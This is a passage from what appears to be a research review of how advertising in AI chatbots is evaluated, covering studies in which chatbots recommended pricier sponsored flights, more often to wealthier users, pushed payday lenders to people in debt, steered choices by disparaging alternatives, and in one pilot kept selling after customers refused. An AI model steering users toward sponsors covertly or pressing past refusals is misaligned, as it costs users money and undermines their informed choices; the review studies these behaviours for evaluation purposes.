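In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the original travel experiment with the sponsored airlines. They derived seven conflicts between user and company from US advertising law and philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, such as being truthful and relevant. In the simplest conflict, the chatbot chooses between a cheap flight and a sponsored flight that costs nearly twice as much. The sponsored flight is worse for the user by design, so no rating is necessary.

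Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus, all of which have successors. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of users who seemed well off from their messages and 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. Neither a single user nor a reader with one transcript could discover this pattern.

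The replication by Maier and colleagues supports the main findings but not every number. They tested ten newer open-weight models and two of the original 23. All ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight more often to richer users. For GPT-3.5, raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by 78 to 80 points, while raising the booking site's commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most 7 points. A statistical model fitted to those results gave a base rate of about 69%, compared with 70% in the original.

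Other figures differed more from the original results. In the plain version of the test, GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored flight in 61% of trials, about 9 points below the original estimate. GPT-4o did so in 45%, whereas the original results implied 71%. Maier and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had since changed the model it offered under that name.

The scoring was the least reproducible part. Besides the mistakes with the judge's output limit and the chatbot's private reasoning, the software at first stored some replies as blank because certain models put the answer in a different field. Even with these errors fixed, the average share of the open-weight models' recommendations that favoured the sponsor ranged from 47% to 71% depending on the judge, so the claim that most of them did would be false with one judge and true with the other two.

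Large differences remained when the judge changed. With GPT-4o as the judge, the open-weight models' rate fell from 46.9% to 1.0% when the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, and the rate with the table was no higher than 1.9% under any judge. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as the chatbots, it fell from 53% to zero. Asking for a table takes little effort, but it is a defence only for people who already suspect that they need one.

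Researchers can count some behaviors without a language-model judge. To find out whether chatbots promoted payday lenders to a user in financial distress, Maier and colleagues searched the replies for the lenders' names and a few phrases such as "payday loan". They found matches in 958 of 1,000 replies from the open-weight models and in all 200 from the OpenAI models. The search also wrongly counts replies that warn against a lender. The researchers put this error below 2% after reading 30 replies, but that sample is too small to support such a precise figure. Even if none of the 30 contained an error, the true rate could be as high as about 10%. An error of that size would not change the conclusion, because the totals are so high.

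A search for "TansyBox" would work equally well if the evaluator knew the sponsor. It would miss a chatbot that promoted the meal kit partly by making home cooking sound tedious. Talking down the alternatives seems to matter a lot. In the book experiment, the tactics most closely linked to choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. Lavish praise for sponsored books was nearly universal, and variation in it was not significantly linked to people's choices.

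Language models found these tactics reliably. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each labelled the chatbot's book descriptions for eleven tactics, and Salvi and colleagues counted a tactic only if all three agreed. On 75 test descriptions, these combined labels agreed with the human labels at an average kappa of 0.88, about the same as the 0.87 between the two human coders. The models had the catalogue entry for each book, so they could check claimed awards and ratings.

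The tactics, together with simple features such as description length, statistically accounted for over 90% of the difference in influence between open and concealed persuasion. This is more encouraging than the earlier results on total cue counts, and suggests that a judge may do better by comparing how a reply treats the sponsored product and its rivals. But the links may not be causal, as with those cues, because the chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation.

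### Whether unnoticed influence is a harm

If someone picks a sponsored book, enjoys it and never learns about the sponsorship, it isn't obvious that anything bad has happened to them. What an evaluator should measure depends on whether it has.

On an experience-based view, influence harms people only if it makes their lives worse, for example through annoyance, regret or a poor purchase. The book experiment gives this view some support. The software chose the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. People in the persuasion groups kept their books about as often as everyone else, and most of those who kept them stuck with that choice after learning the truth. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, although a choice between a book and a dollar is a weak test of it.

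This view doesn't excuse all unnoticed influence. In the replication of the travel experiment, the sponsored flight cost at least $500 more than the alternative. A traveller who never finds out still has that much less to spend on things they would have enjoyed. Someone in debt who follows a recommendation to a payday lender is also worse off, whether or not they notice. Ratings can miss such harms because the people affected may be content.

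On an autonomy-based view, people have an interest in making their own decisions for reasons they can see and assess, and covert steering harms that interest even when the recommendation is good. Tang and colleagues argue similarly in *Ads That Talk Back*. They warn that users may believe their choices are informed and independent when the chatbot is shaping them, and they call for rules that protect autonomy by regulating advertising in sensitive areas such as health.

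People's reactions to the truth are the best evidence here for this view. In the persuasion groups, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points once people knew, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The book had not changed, so these people apparently cared about how they had come to choose it. Someone with an experience-based view could reply that the explanation caused the disappointment and that the readers would have been better off without it. That reply is hard to accept as a general rule, because it would count against telling people about any successful deception.

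The autonomy-based view also leaves unclear which kinds of influence violate autonomy. Shops put profitable goods at eye level, and few people would call that a violation. The book experiment hints at a difference between search pages and chatbots, since people who had used the search page hardly changed their minds when they learned that sponsored books came first. But the search page had also barely influenced them, so they had less to resent. A fairer test would measure whether people minded a chatbot more than a search page that changed their choices just as often.

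## Predicting clicks, purchases and continued use from judge scores

People may not always be able to report how a reply influenced them, so an evaluator could instead ask a judge to predict what they will do. Clicks, purchases and return visits are recorded, and anyone with access to the records can check the predictions. A judge whose predictions matched the records would have criterion validity, even if its scores did not measure trust.

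Such a judge could also save a lot of testing, because people rarely click on chatbot ads. Search Engine Journal's *Trust in AI search could drop with ads, survey shows* reported a click rate of about 0.91% for some early ChatGPT advertisers, compared with an average of 6.4% on Google Search. At 0.91%, a company would have to show each of two ads nearly 50,000 times to have a good chance of detecting that one gets 20% more clicks than the other. That is easy for OpenAI but not for a small company with a new shopping assistant.

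### Asking a judge to answer as a particular user

The simplest method is to describe a person in the judge's prompt and ask how likely that person is to click. Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses*, tried this with realistic personality descriptions. The assigned traits hardly affected the scores, with all correlations below 0.12. Personality affected the wording of the model's answers, but the scores mainly reflected how well written the text was.

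Turner-Smith and colleagues treat personality's small effect on the judge's scores as a failure of the method, and it may be one. But real personalities may not affect clicks much either. Their paper cites a recent meta-analysis that urges caution about how well personality-targeted advertising works. Without records of who clicked, nobody can tell whether the judge's scores understated the effect of personality.

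### A click score built from six features

The alternative method leaves personality out of the prompt. A language model rates each ad from 1 to 5 on relevance, copy quality (how well written it is), novelty, credibility, urgency and warmth. Each score is the average of three such ratings.

The researchers then simulate 30 people by drawing scores on five personality traits from the distribution in the general population. They pair each trait with a feature that it might make more or less appealing, such as openness with novelty. The pairs add up to a personality term, which a formula keeps between −1 and +1. Each simulated person's click score is then

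base = copy quality × relevance / 5

click score = base × (1 + 0.5 × personality term)

with a minimum of 0.2 and a maximum of 5. Suppose an ad has a copy quality of 4 and a relevance of 2. The base is 4 × 2/5, or 1.6. For someone with a personality term of +0.5, the click score is 1.6 × 1.25, or 2.0. For someone with a term of −0.5, it is 1.2.

The ad's final label is the average over all 30 people, which probably removes most of the personality effect. The two people in the example average 1.6, which is the base. Because the researchers measure traits relative to the population average, positive and negative terms should largely cancel, leaving a label close to copy quality times relevance.

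This matters for trust because the base doesn't include credibility. If the TansyBox offer got 4 for copy quality and 5 for relevance, its label would be about 4 whether or not the deadline looked genuine, unless a doubtful deadline also lowered the copy quality rating.

Finally, Turner-Smith and colleagues trained a small model, built on Qwen3-4B, to predict the labels directly from the user's query and the reply. The replies came from NaiAD, a dataset of nearly 59,000 sponsored replies. The model's predictions correlated with the labels at 0.82 on replies held back from training. This is good evidence that the model learned the formula, but it doesn't show whether the formula predicts clicks.

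### Testing the click score

In the main test, the researchers replaced an ad with one for an unrelated product and checked whether the click score fell. It fell in 79% of pairs with the trained model, 67% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60% with GPT-5.5 and 33% with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. There were only 15 pairs, and the trained model's 79% is 11 out of 14, excluding one tie. The 95% interval for that figure runs from about 50% to over 90%, so the trained model may be no better than Claude or GPT-5.5.

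The test also partly measures whether the model learned the formula behind its labels. The formula multiplies by relevance, so cutting an ad's relevance from 5 to 1 removes 80% of the base. A model trained on these labels should therefore lower its score when a dog-food ad replaces a laptop ad. The other judges had no such training. The same applies to a test with 103 invented products, in which the model scored the relevant placement higher every time, although that result does show that the model hadn't just memorised product names.

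The assumption that relevance matters this much is reasonable, but it may be too strict. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's ads got clicks at a reasonable rate and that "the problem came after the click". If some of those clicks went to irrelevant ads, relevance may matter more for purchases than for clicks.

The best evidence comes from five people who each looked at 100 pairs of generated ads and chose the one more likely to be clicked. The trained model agreed with them 86% of the time on average, and with the majority on 92% of pairs. Given the published agreement among the five (a kappa of 0.64), no predictor could have matched individual answers more than about 90% of the time, so the model was close to that limit. The task was probably easier than the one in *LLMAdBench*, where judges choosing which ad to click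 gave inconsistent answers over 40% of the time when the order of the replies was swapped.

But these people were readers guessing what others would click. Turner-Smith and colleagues used no live clicks, and they say the most important next step is to check the scores against real engagement. They also say the scores aren't click probabilities. In their example of how a platform could price ads, the scores convert to values between 0.62 and 0.69, which preserve the ranking but are far above a click rate of 0.91% (0.0091).

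In the pricing example, a higher bid buys more attempts at writing the sponsored reply, and the platform shows the attempt with the highest click score. Since credibility barely affects the labels, this process would do little to stop the platform from choosing a relevant, well-written reply that misleads the user.

### Judge scores and sales

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied real purchases on a Chinese matchmaking platform, where sales agents talk to parents who want to find partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations between parents and human agents on seven qualities from 1 to 5. The researchers oversampled sales, so the parent paid for the service in 25 of the 60 conversations, far above the platform's usual rate of about 0.5%.

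| Quality | Weight in total | Rank correlation with a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 20% | 0.37 |
| Pacing (when to advance and when to pause) | 20% | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 20% | 0.18 |
| Accuracy about the product and price | 10% | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 15% | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 5% | 0.14 |
| Remembering the conversation | 10% | 0.02 |
| Weighted total | 100% | 0.27 |

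Only the first two qualities were significantly associated with sales after a correction for testing all seven. The link between pacing and sales remained when the researchers accounted for conversation length. With 60 conversations, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.25, so the order of the qualities is uncertain. The researchers did not test whether the total was really a worse predictor of sales than its best parts.

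Raising the weight on pacing to 40% and dropping memory increased the total score's correlation from 0.27 to 0.35, but the score for finding out what the customer needs still correlated at least as well on its own.

A composite score doesn't show which qualities produced it. An agent that scored 2 for pacing, 5 for memory and 3 for everything else would have the same weighted total, 3.0, as one that scored 4 for pacing, 1 for memory and 3 for everything else. But the results suggest that the second agent is more likely to make a sale.

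A pilot that compared ten conversations by an AI agent with five by human agents also showed that an average score can hide pushy behavior. The AI agent's average total was slightly higher (2.62 against 2.47), helped by its score for memory, but its pacing score was only 1.6, against 2.4 for the humans. In six of its ten conversations, it kept selling after the customer had refused at least three times. The pilot can't show which kind of agent sells better, because the sample was small and the human conversations all came from completed sales.

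Scoring one reply at a time can also hide the problem, because a judge that doesn't consider the previous five sales pitches may rate the sixth as highly as the first. When the researchers compared the AI agent's next message with a human agent's at 50 points in successful conversations, each won 19 times, with 12 ties.

Chen, Liu and colleagues argue that their findings concern the rubric rather than the judge, and so memory doesn't matter for sales. But they did not compare the judge's scores with human ones, and a judge that scored memory badly could also produce a correlation near zero.

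The study isn't a test of prediction either, as the researchers acknowledge, because the judge scored conversations whose outcome was already settled. Any agent's pacing looks good when the customer wants to buy, and the conversation may contain signs of the coming payment. A stricter test would show the judge only the first part of each conversation.

### The trust ladder

The researchers suspect that sales depend on trust, which they describe with a "trust ladder". A customer starts with no trust, then finds the platform credible, finds the agent helpful, believes that the service works, believes that it could work for their own child, and considers the price reasonable. The last stage covers trust that collapses after the purchase. Claude labeled the stages in 30 successful conversations, and no person checked the labels.

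The top stage of the ladder makes it hard to separate trust from sales. A customer reaches it by discussing the price with an intention to buy, and the pilot used this stage as a stand-in for a sale. It is therefore unsurprising that buyers score high on this kind of trust. Someone who thinks the agent is completely honest but can't afford the service would never reach the top stage.

Half of the conversations that ended in a sale showed problems with trust after the purchase, and many mentioned refunds. The human agents had always used scarcity or urgency when customers got close to buying. A judge tuned to predict sales on this platform might therefore learn to give higher scores to lines like "half price tonight", even if many customers later regretted paying.

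### Simulated users and real ones

Instead of rating a reply from outside, a language model can play the user. To test this against real behaviour, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Imitation*, used records of ads that the Chinese company Tencent had shown to its users. For each of 1,000 test cases, a model predicted whether the user skipped the ad, clicked on it, converted (for example, by buying something) or gave negative feedback. Another model, GLM-4.7, scored how good the written reasoning behind each prediction was. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B:

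| What the model knew about the user's past | Correct predictions | Score for reasoning (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 42% | 86 |
| Other content they had viewed | 42% | 87 |
| Ads they had seen and how they responded | 61% | 90 |
| Both | 61% | 91 |

Knowing how someone had responded to earlier ads helped a lot, whereas Turner-Smith and colleagues found that a description of someone's personality made almost no difference. The two studies aren't directly comparable, but they suggest a judge needs a record of the person's past behavior. That fits the earlier finding that judges predict satisfaction better when they know how the same user has rated other replies.

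The last column shows why readers should be cautious about trusting a judge's explanations. A model can give a sensible account of why someone would click on an ad that the person actually skipped. With no history, the model was wrong more often than right, yet GLM-4.7 gave its reasoning a score of 86. Three people who rated 100 outputs from the finished system gave similar scores, so GLM-4.7's scores were not unusually high.

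With a simple prompt, the model also predicted too many clicks and too few conversions and complaints. A better prompt reduced these errors. Training a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the records raised its accuracy from 57% to 64%, slightly above the larger model's. The ads appeared in Tencent's products, not in chatbot replies, so accuracy could be quite different for chatbots.

Simulated users are also too easy to please in conversations. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same GPT-5.2 agent served both groups, completing 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to give all the necessary details at once and rarely expressed annoyance. When GPT-4o played the customer, about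 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's.

GPT-5.1 then rated the participants' conversations using the same questionnaire they had answered. On scales of three to five options, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 1.11 points and how willing people would be to use the agent again by 0.83 points. It slightly underestimated how often the agent had completed the task. An evaluator who used GPT-5.1's ratings to forecast continued use would have been much too optimistic.

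Even the participants reported only what they thought they would do. They were paid to play customers with problems that weren't their own, and nobody recorded whether they would have come back. None of the studies here compares judge scores with real return visits.

More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Zhou and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings about how people behave. The persona made the model more realistic in some respects, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which role-playing models were also more predictable and cooperative than real users.

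### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI has the data to check whether judge scores predict clicks. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's advertising business had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue by October 2026, and describes a language model that reads the conversation and nominates ads. According to an OpenAI help page, the system selects ads for "expected relevance and outcomes". The company therefore already predicts how users will respond, but outside researchers can't see how accurate its predictions are.

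In March 2026, OpenAI reported that ads had "no impact" on its trust metrics, with low dismissal rates and increasing relevance, but it gave no figures and did not say what the trust metrics were. It also did not say how many people the metrics cover, so "no impact" could mean that trust stayed the same, or that the sample was too small to show a modest decline. OpenAI did not report whether people who see ads keep using ChatGPT.

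In June, eMarketer's *OpenAI makes its case for ChatGPT ads at Cannes Lions* reported that, according to OpenAI's chief revenue officer, the rate at which users close ads had fallen by 50% since February. eMarketer took this as a sign that the ads had become more relevant, which is plausible, but users may also have learned to ignore them, as people do with website banners. Those who disliked the ads most could also have stopped seeing them, because free users can opt out in exchange for fewer daily messages, or pay for a plan without ads. The drop is also hard to interpret without the original rate, since a fall from 2% to 1% matters much less than one from 40% to 20%.

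OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* describes more detailed measurement tools for advertisers, which record purchases, leads and sign-ups after someone engages with an ad. These tools can credit an ad with a sale that would have happened anyway, such as an order the cook was already planning to place with TansyBox. To find out how many sales an ad adds, OpenAI is working with outside firms on experiments that compare geographic areas, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). These experiments can measure an ad's influence on purchases, but not whether users trust ChatGPT less afterwards.

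Advertisers can't fill this gap themselves. They receive only aggregate results, and Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that they can't see which queries OpenAI matches their ads to. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that TansyBox couldn't have a judge score the conversations in which its ad appeared and compare the scores with its sales.

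### Why clicks and continued use are poor stand-ins for trust

A click shows only that someone opened a link. They may have been curious, or may have mistaken the ad for a source, as some of Tang and colleagues' participants did. Clearer labelling could prevent that mistake, reducing clicks while making the chatbot more trustworthy. Many people who trust the chatbot will never click, because they don't want the advertised product.

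Clicks aren't a reliable guide to purchases. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, reported that shops earn much less from a visitor who arrives through a ChatGPT ad than from one who arrives through a Google search ad. OpenAI still has a direct reason to want clicks, because The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* that the company moved from charging for views to charging for clicks.

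A user can make a purchase and still lose trust in the app. The website Stellar Moments summarises an interview in which OpenAI's Awan described a user who buys something from a very relevant ad and then wonders whether the app was listening through the microphone. OpenAI would reportedly count that as a failure because it ranks user trust above revenue, although the purchase would appear as a success in its sales data.

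Continued use seems more closely related to trust than clicks or purchases are, because someone who feels cheated may leave. But people also stay with a chatbot because it is free, it remembers their earlier conversations, or their employer uses it. Someone may keep asking ChatGPT for recipes while no longer trusting its product recommendations.

Retention can stay high even when users distrust the ads in a chatbot. A free user who starts paying for ChatGPT Plus to get rid of the ads is still a customer, and now brings in more revenue. Total user numbers can also hide distrust, because new users can replace those who leave.

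OpenAI could get a clearer answer by withholding ads from a random group of free users for several months. It could compare how many people in each group come back, leave or upgrade, and ask both groups the same questions about trust. The company may already do something like this, since a finding of "no impact" requires a comparison. If it published the results along with judge scores for the same conversations, other researchers could check whether the scores predict continued use or trust.

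## Correcting a judge with a sample of human ratings

A company without OpenAI's records can still pay people to rate a few hundred replies. That is too few to test every wording of an ad, but it may be enough to measure how far off a judge's scores are and correct the average of thousands of its scores. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to make this correction without assuming anything about the model that produces the scores.

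### How the correction works

Suppose a judge scores 10,000 replies containing the TansyBox offer for trust, from 1 to 5, and its average is 3.9. People rate another 200 replies, drawn at random from the same traffic. Their average is 3.3, and the judge's average on the same 200 is 3.8. The judge is 0.5 points too generous where both scores exist, so the evaluator takes 0.5 off the large average:

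corrected average = 3.9 + (3.3 − 3.8) = 3.4

The sum can also be written as 3.3 + (3.9 − 3.8). Here the starting point is the average human rating, and the judge is used only to estimate how much better the 10,000 replies are than the 200 that people rated. A judge that scored every reply one point higher would have averages of 4.9 and 4.8, and the corrected average would still be 3.4. The differences in strictness that made a fixed threshold useless in GEM-Bench therefore don't affect the corrected average.

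The original method always counts the judge's evidence in full, which can do harm. If the judge's scores are as spread out as people's and correlate with them at less than 0.5, the corrected average is less precise than the human average alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by giving the judge's evidence a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average + λ × (judge's average on unrated replies − judge's average on rated replies)

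With n rated and N unrated replies, the best weight is

λ = covariance of human and judge scores / ((1 + n/N) × variance of judge scores)

A useless judge gets a weight, λ, near 0, so the corrected average stays close to the human average. If the judge in the example has the same spread as people and a correlation of 0.57 with them, λ is about 0.56 and the corrected average is 3.36.

### How many human ratings a judge saves

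At the best weight, the variance of the corrected average is

variance = (σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

Here σ² is the variance of the human ratings and ρ is their correlation with the judge's scores. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives this result and, from it, the rule of thumb that when N is much larger than n, the judge reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction ρ². Each human rating is then as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) ratings used without the judge.

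Applied to correlations from earlier studies, the rule gives these values:

| Judge's scores compared with | Correlation | Worth of each human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Real users' satisfaction, judge knows nothing about the user, Wang and colleagues | up to 0.21 | 1.05 |
| The same, with a summary of the user's other ratings | 0.36 | 1.15 |
| Ratings of manipulativeness, Shen and colleagues | 0.57 | 1.5 |
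| Readers' ratings of six qualities, Hu and colleagues | 0.73 | 2.1 |

If human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 200 ratings has a margin of error of 0.14 points. Adding a judge's scores reduces this to 0.11 if they correlate with the human ratings at 0.57, and to 0.10 if they correlate at 0.73.

The last row is too optimistic for most evaluators, because it compares the judge with averages over many readers. In the film conversations that Müller and colleagues studied, one reader's trust score had an estimated reliability of only 0.26. A judge that predicted the average reader perfectly would therefore have a correlation of 0.51 with individual ratings, the square root of that reliability, and each rating would be worth about 1.35 ratings used without the judge. Collecting five ratings per reply would raise the correlation but wouldn't get around this limit, because each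 reply would need five times as many ratings.

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang used automatic scores that predate LLM judges to reduce the cost of human evaluation. The savings were small, with each human rating worth between 1.03 and 1.16 ratings used without the automatic scores. Part of the improvement came from asking the human raters a better question. A clearer questionnaire about trust might likewise save as much money as a newer judge.

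### Correcting a comparison

A company usually wants to know which of two versions is better, and by how much. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) adapted the method to this question and tested it on six collections of machine translations. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 translations with human scores and 800 with only automatic scores.

The results are a strong argument against using a judge alone. One of the automatic scorers, GEMBA, was based on a language model. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time, because many biased scores produce a narrow interval around the wrong value. The corrected intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

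For comparisons, the saving in human ratings depends on how strongly the judge's score *differences* correlate with people's. The saving is likely to be small for ad placement, where judges struggled to predict readers' preferences. A correlation of 0.2 would save 4% of the ratings, as would a correlation of −0.2, because the method can give the judge a negative weight.

Gao and colleagues also found that testing the two versions on different inputs, rather than the same ones, raised the variance of the corrected comparison by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the collection. In simulations with small human samples, the standard significance test gave too many false alarms. A permutation test, which compares the result with those obtained by flipping the direction of each difference at random, was more reliable.

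### NaiAD's corrected scores

*NaiAD* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applied a related correction to advertising. Its dataset contains 58,999 sponsored replies. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 58,376 of them, and the other 623 come from sponsored segments of YouTube videos. Qwen3.6-Plus was the judge, and six people rated 684 replies, just over 1% of the total.

The judge and the raters scored four qualities from 1 to 5:

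- Response relevance is how well the reply meets the user's needs.
- Expression coherence is how clear and logical the text is.
- Ad effectiveness is how clearly the user takes in the product.
- Click-through intent is how likely the user is to click.

None of these is trust, and ad effectiveness may even work against it, since a top score requires a "seamlessly integrated" ad and the prompt for writing the best replies asked for one that was "virtually undetectable".

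The judge's errors differed between qualities, so the researchers corrected the scores for each quality separately. For relevance and coherence, where the judge was too harsh, they fitted a smooth curve that predicts the human rating from the judge's score and a measure of the judge's confidence. For ad effectiveness and click intent, they used a decision tree that sorts replies into groups and adds the group's average human-minus-judge difference to each judge score.

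They chose between the methods using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average number of points the scores in one set would have to move to match the distribution of the other.

| Quality | Correction | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response relevance | Curve | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Expression coherence | Curve | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| Ad effectiveness | Tree | 0.64 | 0.23 |
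| Click-through intent | Tree | 0.37 | 0.29 |

These improvements apply only to the overall distribution of scores. A judge that gave each score the right number of times, but to the wrong replies, would still have a distance of 0.

The guarantee of prediction-powered inference also applies only to averages over the population from which people rated a random sample, not to single replies. Zhang and colleagues use the same name for a method that assigns a corrected score to each of the 58,999 replies. A researcher who treats those scores as human ratings is therefore assuming that the curve or tree is right for each reply.

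### Halo effects in judge scores

The judge's scores for relevance and click intent had a correlation of 0.39 before the correction and 0.00 after it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the first correlation to a halo effect and count the drop to zero as a success.

That is doubtful, because some of the 0.39 was probably real. People are more likely to click on an ad in a reply that helps them, and the researchers built this into the data. For replies planned to have uneven qualities, they set the target for click intent within about a point of the average of the other three. They also generated some replies to be good or bad at everything. An accurate judge should therefore find a positive correlation, so zero suggests that the correction also removed some of the real correlation. The paper's text doesn't give the correlation in the human ratings, which would settle the question.

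The corrected relevance scores also have little variation left. Turner-Smith and colleagues, who trained their click model partly on these scores, report that two thirds of them fall within a band 0.2 points wide.

Halo is hard to measure even with better data. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited twelve LLM judges that scored student essays on several traits. Raw correlations between traits are not evidence of halo on their own, because good writers tend to be good at most things, so the audit removed the effects of essay quality and rater strictness and measured how closely the remaining scores moved together. On one set of essays, whether the judges or the trained human raters had the larger halo depended on the statistical method. The human raters had almost no halo in one version of the analysis (0.00 to 0.07), but in another they had values of 0.36 and 0.47, above the judges' median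 of 0.19.

A common precaution is to have the judge score one quality at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main tests. This stops one score from directly influencing the next, but the same overall impression can still affect every score. NaiAD's scoring prompt asked for a single quality, and the correlation was still 0.39.

### Why matching the spread can't fix the ranking

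Curves and trees that minimise error tend to pull scores towards the middle. Zhang and colleagues wanted a dataset with clearly good and clearly bad replies, so they finished by stretching the corrected scores to match the mean and spread of the human ratings:

final score = human mean + (corrected score − mean of corrected scores) × (human SD / SD of corrected scores)

They then cut off anything below 1 or above 5.

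Suppose the corrected scores have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the human ratings have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. Reply A has a corrected score of 3.2 and reply B has 3.6. The formula gives A a score of 3.0 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.4 and B a score of 3.0 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.2.

B was ahead before and is still ahead. The formula keeps any two replies in the same order because it is a straight line that slopes upwards, as both standard deviations are positive. The cut-off can create ties at 1 or 5 but can't reverse an order. If people actually prefer A, the final step leaves the mistake in place and widens the gap from 0.4 to 0.8 points. The stretching corrects only the levels of the scores, whereas the earlier curves and trees can change the order, since they may shift one reply more than another.

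Stretching predictions to the full spread of human ratings also makes individual scores less accurate. If a well-fitted prediction correlates with human ratings at 0.57, stretching it raises the typical error by about 13%. That may be acceptable when the goal is varied training material, but not when the goal is the best estimate of how people would rate a particular reply.

### Why click intent resisted correction

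Click intent improved least, with the distance falling from 0.37 to 0.29. The best smooth curve was a constant, because terms for the judge's score and confidence didn't improve the fit enough to justify adding them. Using that constant raised the distance to 1.27.

Turner-Smith and colleagues concluded from this that human ratings of click intent cannot be calibrated, citing a Kendall's W of about 0.291. Kendall's W measures agreement among raters, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement, so 0.291 would mean that people barely agreed about which ads they would click. But the 0.2912 in the NaiAD paper is the Wasserstein distance in the table above, where a low value is good, and it does not measure whether the six raters agreed with one another.

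The tree also predicted human ratings of click intent better than the label "uncalibratable" suggests. In cross-validation, it accounted for about 33% of the variation in those ratings, equivalent to a correlation of 0.57. The figure for ad effectiveness, which has not been called uncalibratable, was almost the same at 34%. Click intent may still be unusually subjective, but showing this would require the separate ratings that different people gave to the same replies.

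### What a correction can't supply

Human ratings can correct a judge only on the question the raters answered. If the 200 raters said how smoothly the recipe reads, the corrected average estimates smoothness, even if it is labelled "trust" on the company's dashboard. Likewise, no statistical treatment of NaiAD's four scores would produce a score for a fifth quality.

The method also assumes that the rated and unrated replies come from the same population. NaiAD covers single exchanges with the ad inside the text. A company that found its judge 0.5 points too generous on such ads couldn't subtract 0.5 from scores for visual ads or for a long conversation with a Sponsored Agent. If the judge were only 0.1 points too generous on the new format, the old correction would make the average 0.4 points too low. People also need to rate a random sample, because a correction based only on replies that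 the judge flagged applies only to flagged replies.

Even two chatbots with the same format may need separate corrections. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge scored work that people had produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than human raters did, and work produced with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The 0.18-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but it could matter if the two systems had similar scores.

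Ratings by people who missed the ad create a worse problem. Suppose the judge finds the TansyBox sentence in every reply and gives an average trust score of 3.4, while nine in ten human raters overlook it and the human average is 4.3. The correction adds 0.9 points to the judge's average. The corrected average is a good estimate of the trust people report, but it hides the judge's lower score, which was a warning about the ad.

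### When raters disagree for good reason

Most validation studies merge several people's ratings into one correct answer. In NaiAD, the raters had to resolve some disagreements themselves. Two people scored each reply, and it had to be scored again if their scores differed by 2 or more points. The researchers also describe raters discussing such cases to reach a consensus. The software hid replies with standard answers among the others and deleted a rater's last five records if their score was more than a point from the standard answer.

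Those rules catch careless work. But one reader may find "half price tonight" manipulative while another considers it a normal offer, and neither has made a mistake. Making them agree removes information about how users differ.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when more than one answer is reasonable but raters must choose one. Suppose readers classify 100 sponsored replies. Ten are clearly manipulative, 60 clearly aren't, and for the other 30 every reader thinks either answer is defensible. Readers choose "not manipulative" nine times in ten for those 30, so they flag 13 replies in total.

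One judge labels all 30 doubtful replies "not manipulative" and agrees with readers on 97 of the 100 replies. A second judge labels them "manipulative" and agrees with readers on only 73. The first judge does better on the usual test, but a company that wants to remove every reply a reasonable user could call manipulative needs the second, which finds all 40 of them.

This can happen with real data. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models judge whether online comments were toxic. The model that the usual method selected performed 34% worse than the one they selected by accounting for multiple reasonable answers. They add that their findings also cast doubt on prediction-powered inference, because it treats the human ratings as correct. In the example, this inference would lower the second judge's estimate from 40% towards 13%. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters select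 every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for its use.

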